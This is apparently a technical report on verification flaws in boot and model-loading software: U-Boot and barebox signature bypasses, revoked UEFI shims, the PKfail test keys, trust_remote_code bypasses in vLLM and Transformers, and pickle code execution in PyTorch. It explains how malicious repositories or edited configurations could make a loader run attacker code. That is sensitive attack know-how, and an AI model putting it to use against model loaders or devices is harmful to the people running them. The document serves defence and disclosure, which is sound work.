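According to NVD, the US government's database of security flaws, an attacker could edit the parts list so that the bootloader started different parts from the ones it had verified. The signature would still match, which makes this a bypassable check. The check failed both conditions that the PC cases suggested, because the verified bytes could differ from the bytes the device used, and the file supplied information that its own check relied on.

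The parts list was as easy to alter as a public key inside the signed file would have been. U-Boot's developers had avoided this mistake with the key, and they wrote in the documentation that U-Boot keeps it in its own data for this reason.

### Affected versions and devices

NVD lists the U-Boot flaw, CVE-2026-46728, as affecting versions from 2013.07 up to but not including 2026.04, so it went unfixed for almost 13 years. The same flaw in barebox, CVE-2026-33243, dates from version 2016.03.0. The barebox developers fixed it in 2026.03.1 and, for an older series, in 2025.09.3.

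Other catalogues give different ranges of affected versions. MITRE's *CVE-2026-46728* (2026) lists every U-Boot version before 2026.04. OSV's *CVE-2026-46728* (2026) also lists barebox versions going back to 2009, apparently because it applies U-Boot's range to barebox.

MITRE scores the U-Boot flaw 8.2 out of 10, judging that an attack is simple but needs local access and extensive privileges. *U-Boot FIT Signature Bypass*, a blog post by Lynx, which sells embedded Linux services, explains that the attacker needs some way to alter or replace the FIT file, such as physical access to the device's storage, control of its privileged software, or a compromised update system. The flaw does not provide any of these, but secure boot is supposed to protect a device even when an attacker has one of them.

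This flaw affects only devices that require a signed configuration. Lynx notes that devices that verify each part's own signature use a different code path. Those devices still lack protection against mixing individually signed parts.

### Earlier flaws in the same code

The 2026 flaw largely repeats one from 2020. Dmitry Janushkevich and Andrea Barisani, of the security company F-Secure, found that U-Boot could verify one configuration and then start another. Glass (2020), in *[PATCH v2 00/14] vboot*, explains that an attacker could copy a configuration with its signature and make the copy the default. The `hashed-nodes` list in the copy still pointed to the original, so U-Boot checked the original and then started the copy, which could specify a different kernel.

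The fix, in Glass (2020), *[PATCH v2 07/14] image*, made U-Boot confirm that the configuration it was about to start appeared in `hashed-nodes`. This stopped the reported attack, but U-Boot still relied on the list for everything else.

WithSecure's *Das U-Boot verified boot bypass* (2020) had described a broader problem, which was that U-Boot did not check that `hashed-nodes` matched the parts the configuration would load. If the developers had added a check for every part, not only the configuration, they would probably have prevented the 2026 flaw.

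In 2021 three Intel researchers reported two more flaws, both with a severity of 7.8. Glass (2021), in *[PATCH 0/8] vboot*, describes them:

- **CVE-2021-27097:** U-Boot assumed that the first node in the file was the root, the node that contains all the others. The code that chose what to hash looked for the real root instead. If a file had an extra node in front, U-Boot could verify parts under the real root and load parts from the extra node.
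- **CVE-2021-27138:** When U-Boot looked up a name, it could also accept a node whose name had an @ sign and more text added. It could therefore load a different node from the one the maker had signed.

The developers made U-Boot reject files with these features. The 2026 flaw resembles both, since a signed name again failed to identify one particular part. But the reliance on `hashed-nodes` comes directly from the original design and survived the 2020 fix. The developers added tests for the 2020 and 2021 attacks. These tests help stop those attacks from returning, but would not necessarily reveal a new way to misuse the same list.

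### A repair in public

Apple's Security Engineering and Architecture team reported the 2026 flaw privately and supplied a fix, which Rini posted on 2 March. Ahmad Fatoum, a barebox developer, asked whether the fix would break compatibility between existing bootloaders and newly signed files, and between new bootloaders and existing files. "Sadly yes," Rini replied. A device maker would have had to update the bootloader and everything it starts together, and a mistake could have left devices unable to start.

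Two days later Ludwig Nussel, of Siemens, suggested a simpler solution. The configuration already names the parts it uses, so U-Boot could work out the list itself. Glass (2026), in *[PATCH] FIT*, had been trying the same idea and posted a patch that day. Fatoum (2026), in *[PATCH] boot*, welcomed it because the break in compatibility "would've been a nightmare".

The new code, in Glass (2026), *[PATCH v2] boot*, ignores `hashed-nodes`. U-Boot starts from the configuration, finds each part it names, and builds a list of full paths to the root, the configuration, the parts and their hashes. If a part has no hash, verification fails. Correctly signed files still work, because mkimage was already signing the same nodes.

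This also solves the problem with names. U-Boot finds the parts it will load and checks those, so another node with the same name elsewhere in the file does not matter.

Rini (2026), in *[PATCH v2] boot*, added the change to U-Boot's main code on 9 March. Hauer (2026) proposed the same approach for barebox three days later. barebox now reads `hashed-nodes` only to give a more helpful error message, according to Fatoum (2026), in *[PATCH master] FIT*.

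Rini credited the project's policy of discussing security flaws in public. The policy produced a much better fix within days, but it also gave attackers a description of the flaw before most makers could respond. A test version of U-Boot with the fix was available by 17 March, according to *Notification about FIT Signature Bypass Vulnerability* (Fatoum, 2026). The finished version, 2026.04, followed on 6 April, five weeks after Rini's first message.

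The U-Boot flaw did not get a public catalogue entry until 16 May, although the barebox flaw had one by 20 March. As with Ollama, anyone relying on the catalogues could have missed the U-Boot flaw, in this case for more than two months.

### How far the fix has reached

Linux distributions have responded at different speeds. In August 2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-46728* still listed the version of U-Boot in its trixie release as vulnerable and called the flaw a "minor issue". By mid-November, Debian had fixed it in every release it listed. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-46728* (2026) gave the flaw medium priority, and in early September Ubuntu still had not evaluated any of its supported releases. These ratings may be reasonable for ordinary computers, since few of them depend on U-Boot to verify signatures.

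The Yocto and Buildroot toolkits matter more here because device makers use them to build the software on their devices. In August, Ospire's *CVE-2026-46728* (2026) still listed packages in Yocto's kirkstone release and Buildroot's 2025.02.x series as exploitable.

As with PC firmware, each maker then has to build the fix into its own products. Lynx points out that many makers keep their own modified copies of U-Boot for years, so the version number doesn't reliably show whether a copy has the fix. A copy labelled 2023.01 may include a fix that a maker's newer copy lacks. This makes it very hard to tell how many products are still vulnerable.

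Version 2026.04 has other flaws in how it verifies FIT files. Paganini reports that Binarly found six, two of which could let an attacker run code. Binarly's *Denial of service in U-Boot during FIT image signature verification* describes a less serious one, with a severity of 4.6, in `hashed-strings`, a property beside `hashed-nodes` that gives the size of another area to hash. U-Boot did not check this size, so an extremely large value could crash the device. The developers merged a fix on 12 June. The effect differs from that of CVE-2026-46728, but in both cases U-Boot relied on an unsigned property to decide what to hash.

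### Deciding what to check

A verifier must not take its list of what to check from unsigned data. Either the publisher has to sign the list, or the verifier has to build it from what it is about to use.

Signing the list stops an attacker from editing it, but if the publisher forgets to include a part, the signature is still valid and nothing checks that part. U-Boot's new code also catches this mistake. Lynx warns that some makers' existing files may no longer pass, because a configuration uses a part they left out when signing. This is inconvenient, but the old code was starting those parts without proper verification.

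Working out the list is safe only if the rules for doing so are complete. In July 2026, Daniel Golle pointed out a gap in U-Boot's rules, which Glass (2026), in *[PATCH 2/3] boot* reviewed. Some FIT files contain a large file system that the kernel checks during reading, using a hash tree like Android's. U-Boot does not hash this file system itself, so the protection depends entirely on the root hash in the FIT file, which the signature did not cover. Someone who could write to the device's storage could replace both the file system and its root hash without invalidating the signature.

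Glass had written the March fix to include any new kind of part automatically. But the code included only certain kinds of information attached to each part, and the root hash was not one of them. Golle's change adds the root hash during both signing and verification, and *Merge patch series "boot"* records that the developers accepted it.

An AI model also has parts that belong together, such as its weights, configuration and tokenizer. A verifier that only checks that the files in a signed manifest are unchanged will miss an extra file that the loader also reads. The verifier also needs to compare the manifest with the files the loader will open, and the signature has to cover the list of any exceptions, such as the ignored files that OMS records.

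A checkpoint's index and configuration can direct a loader to other files, so it can be hard to predict which files the loader will open. A verifier could work out the full list from the index and configuration, much as U-Boot now does from its own configuration, as long as the signature covers both files.

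## Old and test-signed boot software that PCs still accept

A PC can correctly verify a genuine signature that covers the whole program and still run dangerous software. *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot*, a July 2026 report from the security company ESET, describes 11 old bootloaders with known weaknesses. Microsoft had signed them years earlier, and most PCs still accepted them. In 2024 Binarly reported that companies had sold hundreds of models of PCs and other devices in which a test key marked "DO NOT TRUST" controlled Secure Boot.

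### The keys and lists in a PC

Most PC makers put two kinds of Microsoft certificate on Secure Boot's allow list, one for Microsoft's own boot software and one for software that Microsoft signs for other companies, such as Linux bootloaders and recovery tools. Microsoft therefore decides much of what can run on a PC before the operating system starts.

The deny list, which overrides the allow list, consists mostly of hashes of individual programs. When a PC starts, it uses a copy of this list in its own firmware storage rather than looking the list up online. A revocation therefore protects a PC only after this copy is updated, and Red Hat's *UEFI Secure Boot* explains that the operating system or a firmware update has to do this.

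A single key, the Platform Key, ranks above both lists. Whoever holds its private half can approve new keys for changing the lists, and so control which boot software the PC accepts.

### Eleven forgotten shims

Linux distributions update their bootloaders often, and sending every new version to Microsoft for signing would be slow. Microsoft instead signs a shim, a small bootloader that rarely changes. The shim contains the distribution's own certificate and uses it to check the next program, usually a larger bootloader called GRUB 2. GRUB 2 then checks the Linux kernel. The distribution can sign new versions of GRUB 2 and the kernel without Microsoft.

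One Microsoft signature can therefore lead a PC to trust many programs. The number ranged from fewer than ten to almost a hundred among the shims that ESET found. Some of these programs dated from 2013, and many probably had publicly known flaws.

All 11 shims came from version 0.9 or earlier of the shared shim code. CERT/CC's *Microsoft-signed UEFI shim bootloaders vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026) traces them to Linux distributions, including Red Hat Enterprise Linux, CentOS and Oracle Linux, and to specialised products such as a disk-wiping program and a Finnish exam system. It lists eight under CVE-2026-8863 and the Red Hat and CentOS shims under CVE-2026-10797. One of the two openSUSE shims has no CVE number.

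CVE-2026-10797 is a flaw in how a shim checks the next program's certificate for revocation. A signed program records the length of its signature in two places. The shim used one to verify the signature and the other to check for revocation, so it could miss a revoked certificate. The shim developers fixed this about ten years ago, but the flaw had no CVE number until ESET's report. ESET says it affects version 0.9 and below, so CERT/CC's list may understate how many of the 11 have it.

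Since version 15.3, shims have refused to start programs below a minimum security version. Older shims lack this check, so they will start copies of GRUB 2 that a newer shim would reject.

An attacker with administrator access could bring one of these shims to a PC that had never run Linux, as long as the PC accepted the certificate that Microsoft used for other companies' software. GIGABYTE told CERT/CC that its products were "not susceptible" because its firmware did not include the shims. But GIGABYTE added in the same statement that a PC without the new deny list may still be open to attack from a shim on a USB drive.

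The Microsoft certificate behind the shims expired on 27 June 2026, but PCs still accept them because firmware ignores the expiry date when it verifies a boot program. If it enforced the date, PCs whose bootloaders had only the old signature would have stopped booting that day.

Once the old certificate expires, Microsoft can no longer sign new software with it. Microsoft warns that PCs without its 2023 certificates will no longer be able to get security updates for their boot software. After expiry, a PC can therefore miss new fixes but still run old, faulty programs.

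ESET reported the shims to CERT/CC on 16 February 2026, and Microsoft revoked all 11 by adding them to the deny list on 9 June, three weeks later than first planned. CERT/CC advises organisations to update the allow list and boot software before applying the deny list, because otherwise a PC may reject its own new bootloader.

Sources disagree about who was at fault. A press account quoted in *Long-Lived Vulnerability in Microsoft Secure Boot* (Schneier, 2026) blames Microsoft for not revoking the shims after researchers found flaws in them. CERT/CC points to companies that made their own versions of shim and did not update them. Both contributed, but updating the products would not have been enough, because attackers could still have used the old copies.

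The press account also says Secure Boot was trivial to bypass for 13 of its 14 years. That figure seems to be based on the age of the oldest shim, but some of the relevant flaws became public only later.

More old shims may still be in circulation. Since 2017, shim's maintainers have reviewed new submissions in public before Microsoft signs them. Earlier shims have no public review record, and ESET says nobody can reliably tell how many of them are still trusted by PCs.

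### Signed tools that can run unsigned code

On 18 June 2026, nine days after the shims were revoked, CERT/CC published another of ESET's findings. *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (VU#457458) lists 12 programs that hardware makers had signed with their own keys. Eleven are UEFI shells and one is a version of GRUB 2.

These programs can let unsigned code run even if they contain no programming mistakes, because their ordinary commands are enough to get around Secure Boot, as with the shell in AMI's firmware. *Signed and Dangerous* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) calls such programs "double-use modules". Binarly's own survey had found 30 trusted shells, 29 of which had a hardware maker's signature.

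Each program puts fewer PCs at risk than the shims do, because it works only on PCs that trust the particular maker's certificate. An attacker also needs administrator or physical access.

GIGABYTE said it would remove the tool it had signed from its update packages, but people who already have a copy can still use it until the deny list blocks it. AMD, which can assign catalogue numbers itself, declined to issue one because its affected products no longer receive security support. CERT/CC nevertheless lists AMD as "not affected", which could mislead someone who still owns one of those products. Acer, whose name appears on five of the 12 entries, had not sent a statement.

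### A test key in finished products

The firmware company AMI gives PC makers a sample Platform Key to use during development. Makers were supposed to replace it with their own key before selling a product, but many did not. Binarly named this failure PKfail (CVE-2024-8105).

The certificate for the most common test keys was named "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK", but this warning could help only if someone read it. CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) explains that no automatic safeguard kept such keys out of finished products.

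A shared test key is risky because a leak at one company endangers the products of every other company that uses it. *PKfail* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2024) reports that in January 2023 someone published files on GitHub that included the private half of one of AMI's keys. The repository's owner deleted the files in May, and AMI had the remaining copies on GitHub taken down in June. Anyone who had already copied the key could still use it to change what an affected PC trusted.

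Binarly's first list had almost 900 device models, according to TechRadar's *Secure Boot has a major security issue*. The affected firmware dated from May 2012 to June 2024, and Binarly found 22 different test keys in it. Candid.Technology later reported a slightly higher count in its headline, *PKfail flaw affects 972 devices, 791 firmware*.

Some of these devices were in more danger than others. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, found the leaked key in 364 products from seven companies, including Acer, Dell and Lenovo. An attacker would need a different private key to attack devices with the other test keys. Makers were still releasing firmware with the leaked key in 2024, although its certificate had expired in November 2021.

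Binarly traces the first public warning to 2016, when the problem was catalogued as CVE-2016-5247. In 2019 the Linux Vendor Firmware Service, which distributes firmware updates to Linux users, began checking the files it received for test keys, but makers that released firmware in other ways could still overlook them.

Binarly's report had a much greater effect. Its researchers found test keys in about 10% of 80,000 firmware images from the past decade or so. By May 2025, Matrosov and Pagani had found no test keys in firmware released that year, and in October they reported "almost no" affected firmware from 2025.

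Older devices remain a problem. Binarly also runs a free service that checks firmware for test keys, and by October 2025 it had found them in 1,380 of the 13,125 images uploaded to it. The uploads are not a random sample, since people may be more likely to check a device they already suspect, but they show that the problem went beyond ordinary PCs and AMI. *PKfail Two Months Later* (Pagani, 2024) reports test keys in medical devices, cash machines and voting machines, and a 2011 test key from Insyde in devices still on sale.

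The deny list cannot fix PKfail, because whoever holds the Platform Key can change the list. An affected device needs a new Platform Key, which usually comes in a firmware update. Supermicro said its latest firmware had solved the problem, while Intel said it no longer supported its affected products. Microsoft and its partners also released a tool for replacing the key.

Unlike the Platform Key, which can be replaced, Intel Boot Guard relies on a hash that the maker fixes permanently in the hardware. This prevents an attacker from changing the hash, but it also prevents the maker from changing it after a leak. In 2023 a criminal group stole and published four Boot Guard private keys from the PC maker MSI, affecting 116 of its devices. Matrosov and Pagani found that some firmware released in 2025 still depended on leaked Boot Guard keys.

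### Why revocation is slow

PCs have limited space for the deny list of boot software they should reject. BootHole, a flaw made public in 2020, affected many versions of GRUB 2 from many companies. According to *SBAT.md*, a design document by the shim developers, revoking the affected software added 150 hashes and three certificates to the deny list, which used 10 kB of the roughly 32 kB that a PC typically has for it. Three such events would nearly fill the list.

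To solve this, the developers began revoking old versions by number. Each program carries a security number inside its signed contents, and the shim keeps a minimum for each kind of program. For example, if researchers find a serious flaw in GRUB 2, every distribution can release a fixed copy with its number raised from 3 to 4. Once the minimum is also 4, the shim refuses every copy numbered 3 or below, however many there are. Microsoft added a similar system to the Windows bootloader in 2024.

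| What to revoke | What it blocks | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The hash of a file | One exact program | A widespread flaw can need hundreds of entries |
| A certificate | Everything signed with it | It also blocks safe programs |
| Versions below a minimum | All older copies of a program | Old bootloaders do not enforce the minimum |

Version numbers give PCs some of the protection that Android phones have against being rolled back to old software. *UEFI virtual machine firmware hardening through snapshots and attack surface reduction* (2021) had called such protection "nearly impossible" on PCs that could only revoke individual files or certificates. But the bootloader, not the firmware, enforces the minimum version number, so an attacker can avoid the check by using an old bootloader that the firmware still accepts. The hashes of the 11 shims therefore had to be added to the deny list.

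A revocation can also stop a working PC from starting. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) describes the company's response to BlackLotus, malware that used old Windows bootloaders to get past Secure Boot. Microsoft first tried to list the vulnerable bootloaders, then decided to revoke the 2011 certificate used to sign all of them. Revoking it would also block old recovery drives and installation discs.

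Some PCs' firmware failed to install the new lists, and some virtual machines would not start afterwards. An owner cannot undo the revocation while using Secure Boot, even by erasing the disk. Microsoft began the process in May 2023 but left the revocation optional, and in August 2026 it still had not set a date for making it compulsory.

Microsoft's caution seems reasonable, because a faulty revocation could disable far more PCs than the malware would. Raising version numbers is less drastic but can also cause trouble. Burmashev (2024), in *SBAT revocation mechanism and managing it in Linux distributions*, notes that updates that year stopped some computers with two operating systems from starting properly.

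Revocation also depends on many organisations using the same information. In July 2024 Microsoft added vulnerable programs to its deny list, but the UEFI Forum, the industry body meant to publish the definitive list, did not add them to its list. Matrosov and Pagani found that the two lists differed for about six months. Anyone who relied on the Forum's list was not protected against a publicly known way around Secure Boot. Microsoft's public collection of files has since become the definitive source.

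*Broken Trust* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2026) describes HybridPetya, malware that uses a vulnerable signed program to get past Secure Boot on PCs with outdated revocation lists. ESET found it on a website for sharing malware samples, which does not by itself show that anyone has used it in an attack.

### Signed by a trusted party and safe to run now

A signature stays valid even after researchers find a flaw in the signed file. To decide whether the file is still safe to run, a device also needs recent information about what its maker or others have withdrawn. The old shims passed because devices lacked that information. In PKfail, even the identity of the trusted party was in doubt, because anyone with the leaked key could act as the owner of an affected PC.

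Signed model weights have the same limitation. An old checkpoint's signature can remain valid after the publisher replaces the checkpoint, so an attacker may be able to substitute the old version for the new one. Keyless signing, which uses short-lived keys, makes a key leak like AMI's less likely but does not revoke existing signatures.

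## The setting that failed to stop models from running code: vLLM and Transformers

The `trust_remote_code` setting in the loaders Transformers and vLLM lets users choose whether to run the Python code that comes with some AI models. Secure Boot, by contrast, doesn't leave users to choose which programs a PC may start. Between December 2025 and June 2026, security catalogues published five flaws that let a model run code from the internet while `trust_remote_code` was off.

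### Why some models include code

A configuration file could fully describe most early neural networks, because they used standard layers. Newer language models often have parts that a configuration file can't describe, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*. For example, a research group might invent a new way to keep track of word order. The model would work only with code for the new part, and if the group didn't publish that code, every user would have to write it themselves.

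The study found code of this kind in 36,697 repositories on Hugging Face, or 1.74% of the total. It identified them by their tags and file names, so fewer models may actually need their own code. Most people could therefore refuse all such code and still run nearly every model on the hub. But the exceptions include well-known models such as DeepSeek-R1, and repositories with their own code are becoming more common. Publishers created fewer than 100 of them a month in late 2022 and 4,898 in April 2025.

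Hugging Face's malware scanning may not help much with this code. The researchers tried four scanning tools like those the hub uses, and none reported a problem in the code that runs during loading. That code may have been harmless, but the tools mainly look for malicious weights files, so the result is weak evidence either way.

### What the setting promises

`trust_remote_code` is off by default. Hugging Face's *Auto Classes* page advises users to turn it on only for repositories they trust and whose code they have read, because the code will run on their machine. With the setting off, Transformers should build a model using only its own library's code. vLLM, which organisations use to run language models on servers, has a setting with the same name and purpose.

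Turning the setting on permits the loader to run a model's code without examining it or checking a signature, so a malicious program runs as readily as a useful one. When the setting is off, the loader doesn't have to verify a signature, but it does have to refuse in every place where it could run a model's code.

There are many such places because a model can consist of several smaller ones. A model that answers questions about pictures usually has one part for images and another for text. The loader may set up each part in a separate step, and each step has to apply the user's decision. The configuration file names the model's Python code in an entry called `auto_map`, which can also point to a repository other than the one the user chose.

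| Flaw | Where the setting failed | Affected versions | Fixed in | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-66448 | Configuration code for one model | vLLM before 0.11.1 | 0.11.1 | 7.1 or 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-22807 | Start-up | vLLM 0.10.1 to 0.13.0 | 0.14.0 | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-27893 | Two model files | vLLM 0.10.1 to 0.17.1 | 0.18.0 | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-4372 | Downloaded kernels | Transformers before 5.3.0 | 5.3.0 | 7.8 |
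| CVE-2026-5241 | LightGlue models | Transformers before 5.5.0 | 5.5.0 | 7.7 to 9.6 |

### Three flaws in vLLM

CVE-2025-66448, which NVD's *CVE-2025-66448 Detail* dates to 1 December 2025, was in the code that read the configuration of one model, Nemotron Nano VL. This code downloaded and ran whatever the `auto_map` entry for the model's image-handling part pointed to, without checking the setting.

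GCVE's *GHSA-8FR4-5Q9J-M8GM* (2025) explains that an attacker could publish a harmless-looking repository whose configuration pointed to malicious code in a second one. A user could have read every file in the first repository without finding the malicious code.

Wiz's *CVE-2025-66448* reports that GitHub scored this flaw 7.1 and NVD scored it 8.8. GitHub's score is lower because GitHub assumed that the attack is difficult and that the attacker already has some privileges. NVD's score seems to better fit the attack in the advisory, which needs only two repositories and a user who loads one of them.

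vLLM's developers fixed the flaw by deleting the faulty configuration code altogether, as Miggo's *CVE-2025-66448* notes. This removed one unsafe path, but vLLM had others.

CVE-2026-22807 became public seven weeks later. When vLLM started, it read the `auto_map` entries in a model's configuration to choose an architecture, and it ran the code they named even with the setting off. According to OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026), this happened before the server handled any requests. An attacker therefore needed only some influence over which model the server loaded, not access to the server.

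In both cases, vLLM relied on the same Transformers function to fetch and run the code. The December fix removed one use of that function but left another. A search for every use of it would probably have found the start-up flaw too.

CVE-2026-27893 followed in late March 2026. Two files, for the models Nemotron VL and Kimi K2.5, each loaded part of a model with `trust_remote_code` permanently set to true, whatever the user had chosen. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) notes that vLLM already contained both earlier fixes, but these two files were on "different code paths".

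The advisory does not explain why the developers wrote "true" into the files. They may have done it because these parts of the models needed their own code to load. The advisory recommends using the user's actual choice instead, and showing a clear error if a part needs code that the user has not allowed. Without a clear error, a programmer may be tempted to fix the failure by granting permission again.

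Each update before version 0.18.0 left at least one of the other flaws in place. NVD confirms that 0.18.0 fixed the two model files. Companies that build vLLM into their own products then had to update those products too. NVD's record lists several Red Hat products as affected, and Red Hat was still adding details of its updates in July.

Another catalogue entry, CVE-2026-4944, almost certainly describes the same flaw as CVE-2026-27893. Red Hat's *Bug 2482829 (CVE-2026-4944)* (2026) names the same two files, in vLLM 0.14.1, and calls the problem an incomplete fix for the two earlier flaws. In July this entry still gave no fixed version, so anyone who looked up only CVE-2026-4944 would not have learned that vLLM 0.18.0 solved the problem.

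Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* page correctly describes the danger as mainly to servers that load Nemotron VL or Kimi K2.5 models, but an organisation that has never chosen either model may still be at risk. The loader reads the model type from the repository's own configuration, so an attacker can specify a type whose loading code has a flaw.

### Two flaws in Transformers

In March 2025, Transformers added support for downloading kernels, small programs that speed up particular calculations, usually on a GPU. If a model's settings named a kernel in an online repository, Transformers could download the Python code there and run it. The `trust_remote_code` setting did not apply to this feature, and the vulnerability CVE-2026-4372 let a model's configuration file choose the kernel.

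The developers had partly guarded against this. Pluto Security, which found the flaw, reports in *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* that Transformers ignored a model's value for the public option that selects a kernel and used the caller's choice instead. But an internal option had the same effect, and Transformers copied its value from the model's configuration without checking it. Transformers removed the internal option when it saved a configuration, but this doesn't protect against a file that an attacker has written by hand.

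GCVE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security gives a narrower range, from 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and found that the attack works only if the user has installed the optional `kernels` package. The narrower range is probably right, because Pluto Security traced when the vulnerable code entered the library. GCVE's official range is still the simpler guide for deciding whether to update.

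Pluto Security also counted about 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions over roughly six months, a figure that SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* repeats. The figure greatly overstates how many people were in danger, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly and the `kernels` package had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. In May 2026 CISA had no record of anyone exploiting the flaw.

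The fix made two changes, according to Penligent's *CVE-2026-4372, the Transformers Config Bug That Broke Model Loading*. Transformers no longer accepts the internal option from a model's configuration. It also loads kernels only from Hugging Face's own collection unless the user has turned on `trust_remote_code`. The second change is more useful in the long run because it applies the user's decision just before the code would run, so it would still work if a programmer later added another option that could select a kernel.

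Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March 2026, but the flaw did not get a public catalogue entry until 24 May. Around then, the vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

The other Transformers flaw, CVE-2026-5241, involved LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. LightGlue relies on a second model to find the points. LightGlue's configuration file could set its own `trust_remote_code` value, which Transformers used when loading the second model. The downloaded file could therefore override a user's refusal to run outside code.

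The description in GCVE's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) mentions only version 5.2.0, but the same record lists every version before 5.5.0 as affected. If the wider range is correct, anyone who had installed 5.3.0 to fix the kernel flaw still needed another update. Demonstration code was available by June.

OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) rates the vulnerability's severity at 7.7 and assumes that an attack is difficult, while Securitricks' *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) rates it at 9.6. The lower score may understate the danger a little, since the attacker mainly has to publish a model and persuade someone to load it.

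According to ZeroPath's *Quick Look* (2026), an analysis the company generated with AI, the repair added an automatic test that flags any model file in the Transformers library that sets `trust_remote_code` itself. A similar test in vLLM could have caught the two files that always set it to "true".

### Skipped and bypassable permissions

The vLLM flaws are all skipped checks. In the first two, vLLM never read the setting. In the two model files, the hardcoded "true" had much the same effect as Ollama's Windows routine, which reported success for every update.

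LightGlue is a clear case of a bypassable check. Transformers checked a permission before loading the second model, but it read that permission from the file the user had decided not to trust. U-Boot had the same flaw, because its list of parts to check was unsigned.

The kernel flaw has elements of both. Transformers did not check the permission when it loaded a kernel, and an attacker could get around the guard on the public option by using the internal one.

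None of the five flaws is a misordered check, but ZeroPath lists one that comes closer, CVE-2026-44513 in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. Diffusers checked the permission when it downloaded a model instead of when it loaded the code, so the check did not cover code that reached the loader in some other way.

The labels fit less well here than for firmware. When an attacker bypasses a signature check, a device accepts a false file as genuine. `trust_remote_code` does not check whether a file is genuine. In these flaws, the loader ran code even though the user had forbidden it regardless of who wrote it.

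### Enforcing one decision everywhere

The closer similarity to firmware is that one decision is hard to apply on every code path. AMI's firmware removed one entry for the UEFI shell but could miss another, and vLLM blocked a model's code on some paths but ran it on others.

One solution is to put the check inside the function that fetches and runs the code, so that it happens whichever part of the program calls the function. This would probably have prevented the first two vLLM flaws, which relied on the same function. It would not have helped with LightGlue or the two vLLM model files, because there the rest of the program called the function with permission already granted. It would also have missed the kernel flaw, because Transformers fetched kernels with a different function.

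A stronger approach would be to refuse to run models' own code anywhere in the program, with no way for a model file or configuration to override the refusal. This could have stopped all five flaws, as long as the developers applied it to kernels too. Someone who wanted to let one trusted model run its own code, but not others, would have to run them in separate programs, which is less convenient but safer.

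Developers have to decide what counts as outside code. Transformers required permission to run custom text-generation code from the hub, but it ran the same kind of code from a folder on the user's computer without permission. SemanticDiff's *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`* records a change that treats both as outside code. The old rule was risky because people often download a model to a folder and load it later, so code in a local folder may have been written by someone else.

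Users can also limit the damage from paths that nobody has found yet. For the two vLLM model files, Red Hat recommends loading only trusted models and blocking access to untrusted repositories. Blocking access would stop a loader from fetching code from a second repository, but not from running code already in the model's folder.

### What a signature would have changed

A signature would help against only some attackers. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* describes three ways for malicious code to reach a user. An attacker can publish a harmful version of a model, take over a trusted publisher's account, or alter the files in transit or in storage.

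Signatures work best against altered files. In the kernel and LightGlue flaws, changing a few configuration values could make the loader run an attacker's code, even if the weights stayed the same. A signature would expose that change only if it covered the configuration, not just the weights.

An attacker who steals a publisher's password to the hub can sign altered files only if they also get the signing key, so the effect of an account takeover depends on where the publisher keeps that key.

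A signature does not stop malicious publishers, who can sign their own harmful models. This is a serious limitation because the advisories for these five flaws mostly describe attackers who publish their own repositories. A signature would help only if the user had already decided which publishers to accept and the loader rejected models from all others.

Many people seem willing to download models from publishers they do not know. Pluto Security cites a malicious repository that was downloaded about 244,000 times in less than 18 hours, even though its victims had to start the harmful program themselves. Some of those downloads may have been automatic, but a valid signature from an unfamiliar name would probably not have deterred many people.

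A publisher's signature may also fail to cover all the code that runs. If a signed configuration points to a second repository, the signature doesn't cover the code there, and that repository's owner could later replace the code without invalidating the signature. To prevent this, the signed files would have to include a hash of the outside code, and the loader would have to check the code against it.

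vLLM could run an attacker's code while it was still reading the Nemotron configuration, so verifying the signature after that step would have been too late. A loader would need to verify all the files before interpreting any of them.

According to Hugging Face's *🤗 Kernels*, the `kernels` package now loads code only from trusted publishers by default, and users must turn on `trust_remote_code` to load anyone else's. Hugging Face is also adding signatures to kernels, which could help confirm that a kernel came from the publisher the user trusts.

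## When loading a weights file runs a program: PyTorch and other file readers

Turning off `trust_remote_code` should stop a loader from running the Python files that come with a model, but it doesn't affect how the loader reads the weights file. Some weights files contain instructions that run as the loader reads them. Others hold only numbers and a description of how to arrange them, but a faulty loader can mishandle these files too.

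### Why a pickle file is a program

Python programmers can define new kinds of object whenever they like, so no fixed layout could store them all. A pickle file instead holds instructions for rebuilding each object, and Python carries them out in order. For one layer of a model, the instructions do roughly this:

1. Make an empty dictionary, which stores values under names.
2. Find PyTorch's function for rebuilding a tensor, and call it with the tensor's shape and the location of its numbers.
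3. Store the result in the dictionary under the layer's name.

Step 2 is dangerous because ordinary pickle imports and calls whatever function the file specifies. A malicious file can specify one that runs commands on the computer.

According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, `torch.save` and `torch.load`, which save and load checkpoints, still use pickle by default. A checkpoint is normally a ZIP archive with the pickle instructions in one file and the numbers in others. Almost all of a large checkpoint is plain numbers, but an attacker only has to change the small file of instructions.

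In *BC-Breaking Change*, PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki gives the example of a ByteDance intern who attacked a large training cluster by putting malicious code in checkpoints. Loading only ByteDance's own files would not have prevented this, because the intern worked there.

### PyTorch's restricted mode

In 2022 PyTorch added the `weights_only` option, which makes `torch.load` follow the file's instructions with PyTorch's own reader instead of Python's. This reader cannot import anything, according to PyTorch, and can call only the functions needed to rebuild tensors and a few simple types, such as text and lists. Any other function causes an error unless the user has added it to an allow list, which works on the same principle as Secure Boot's.

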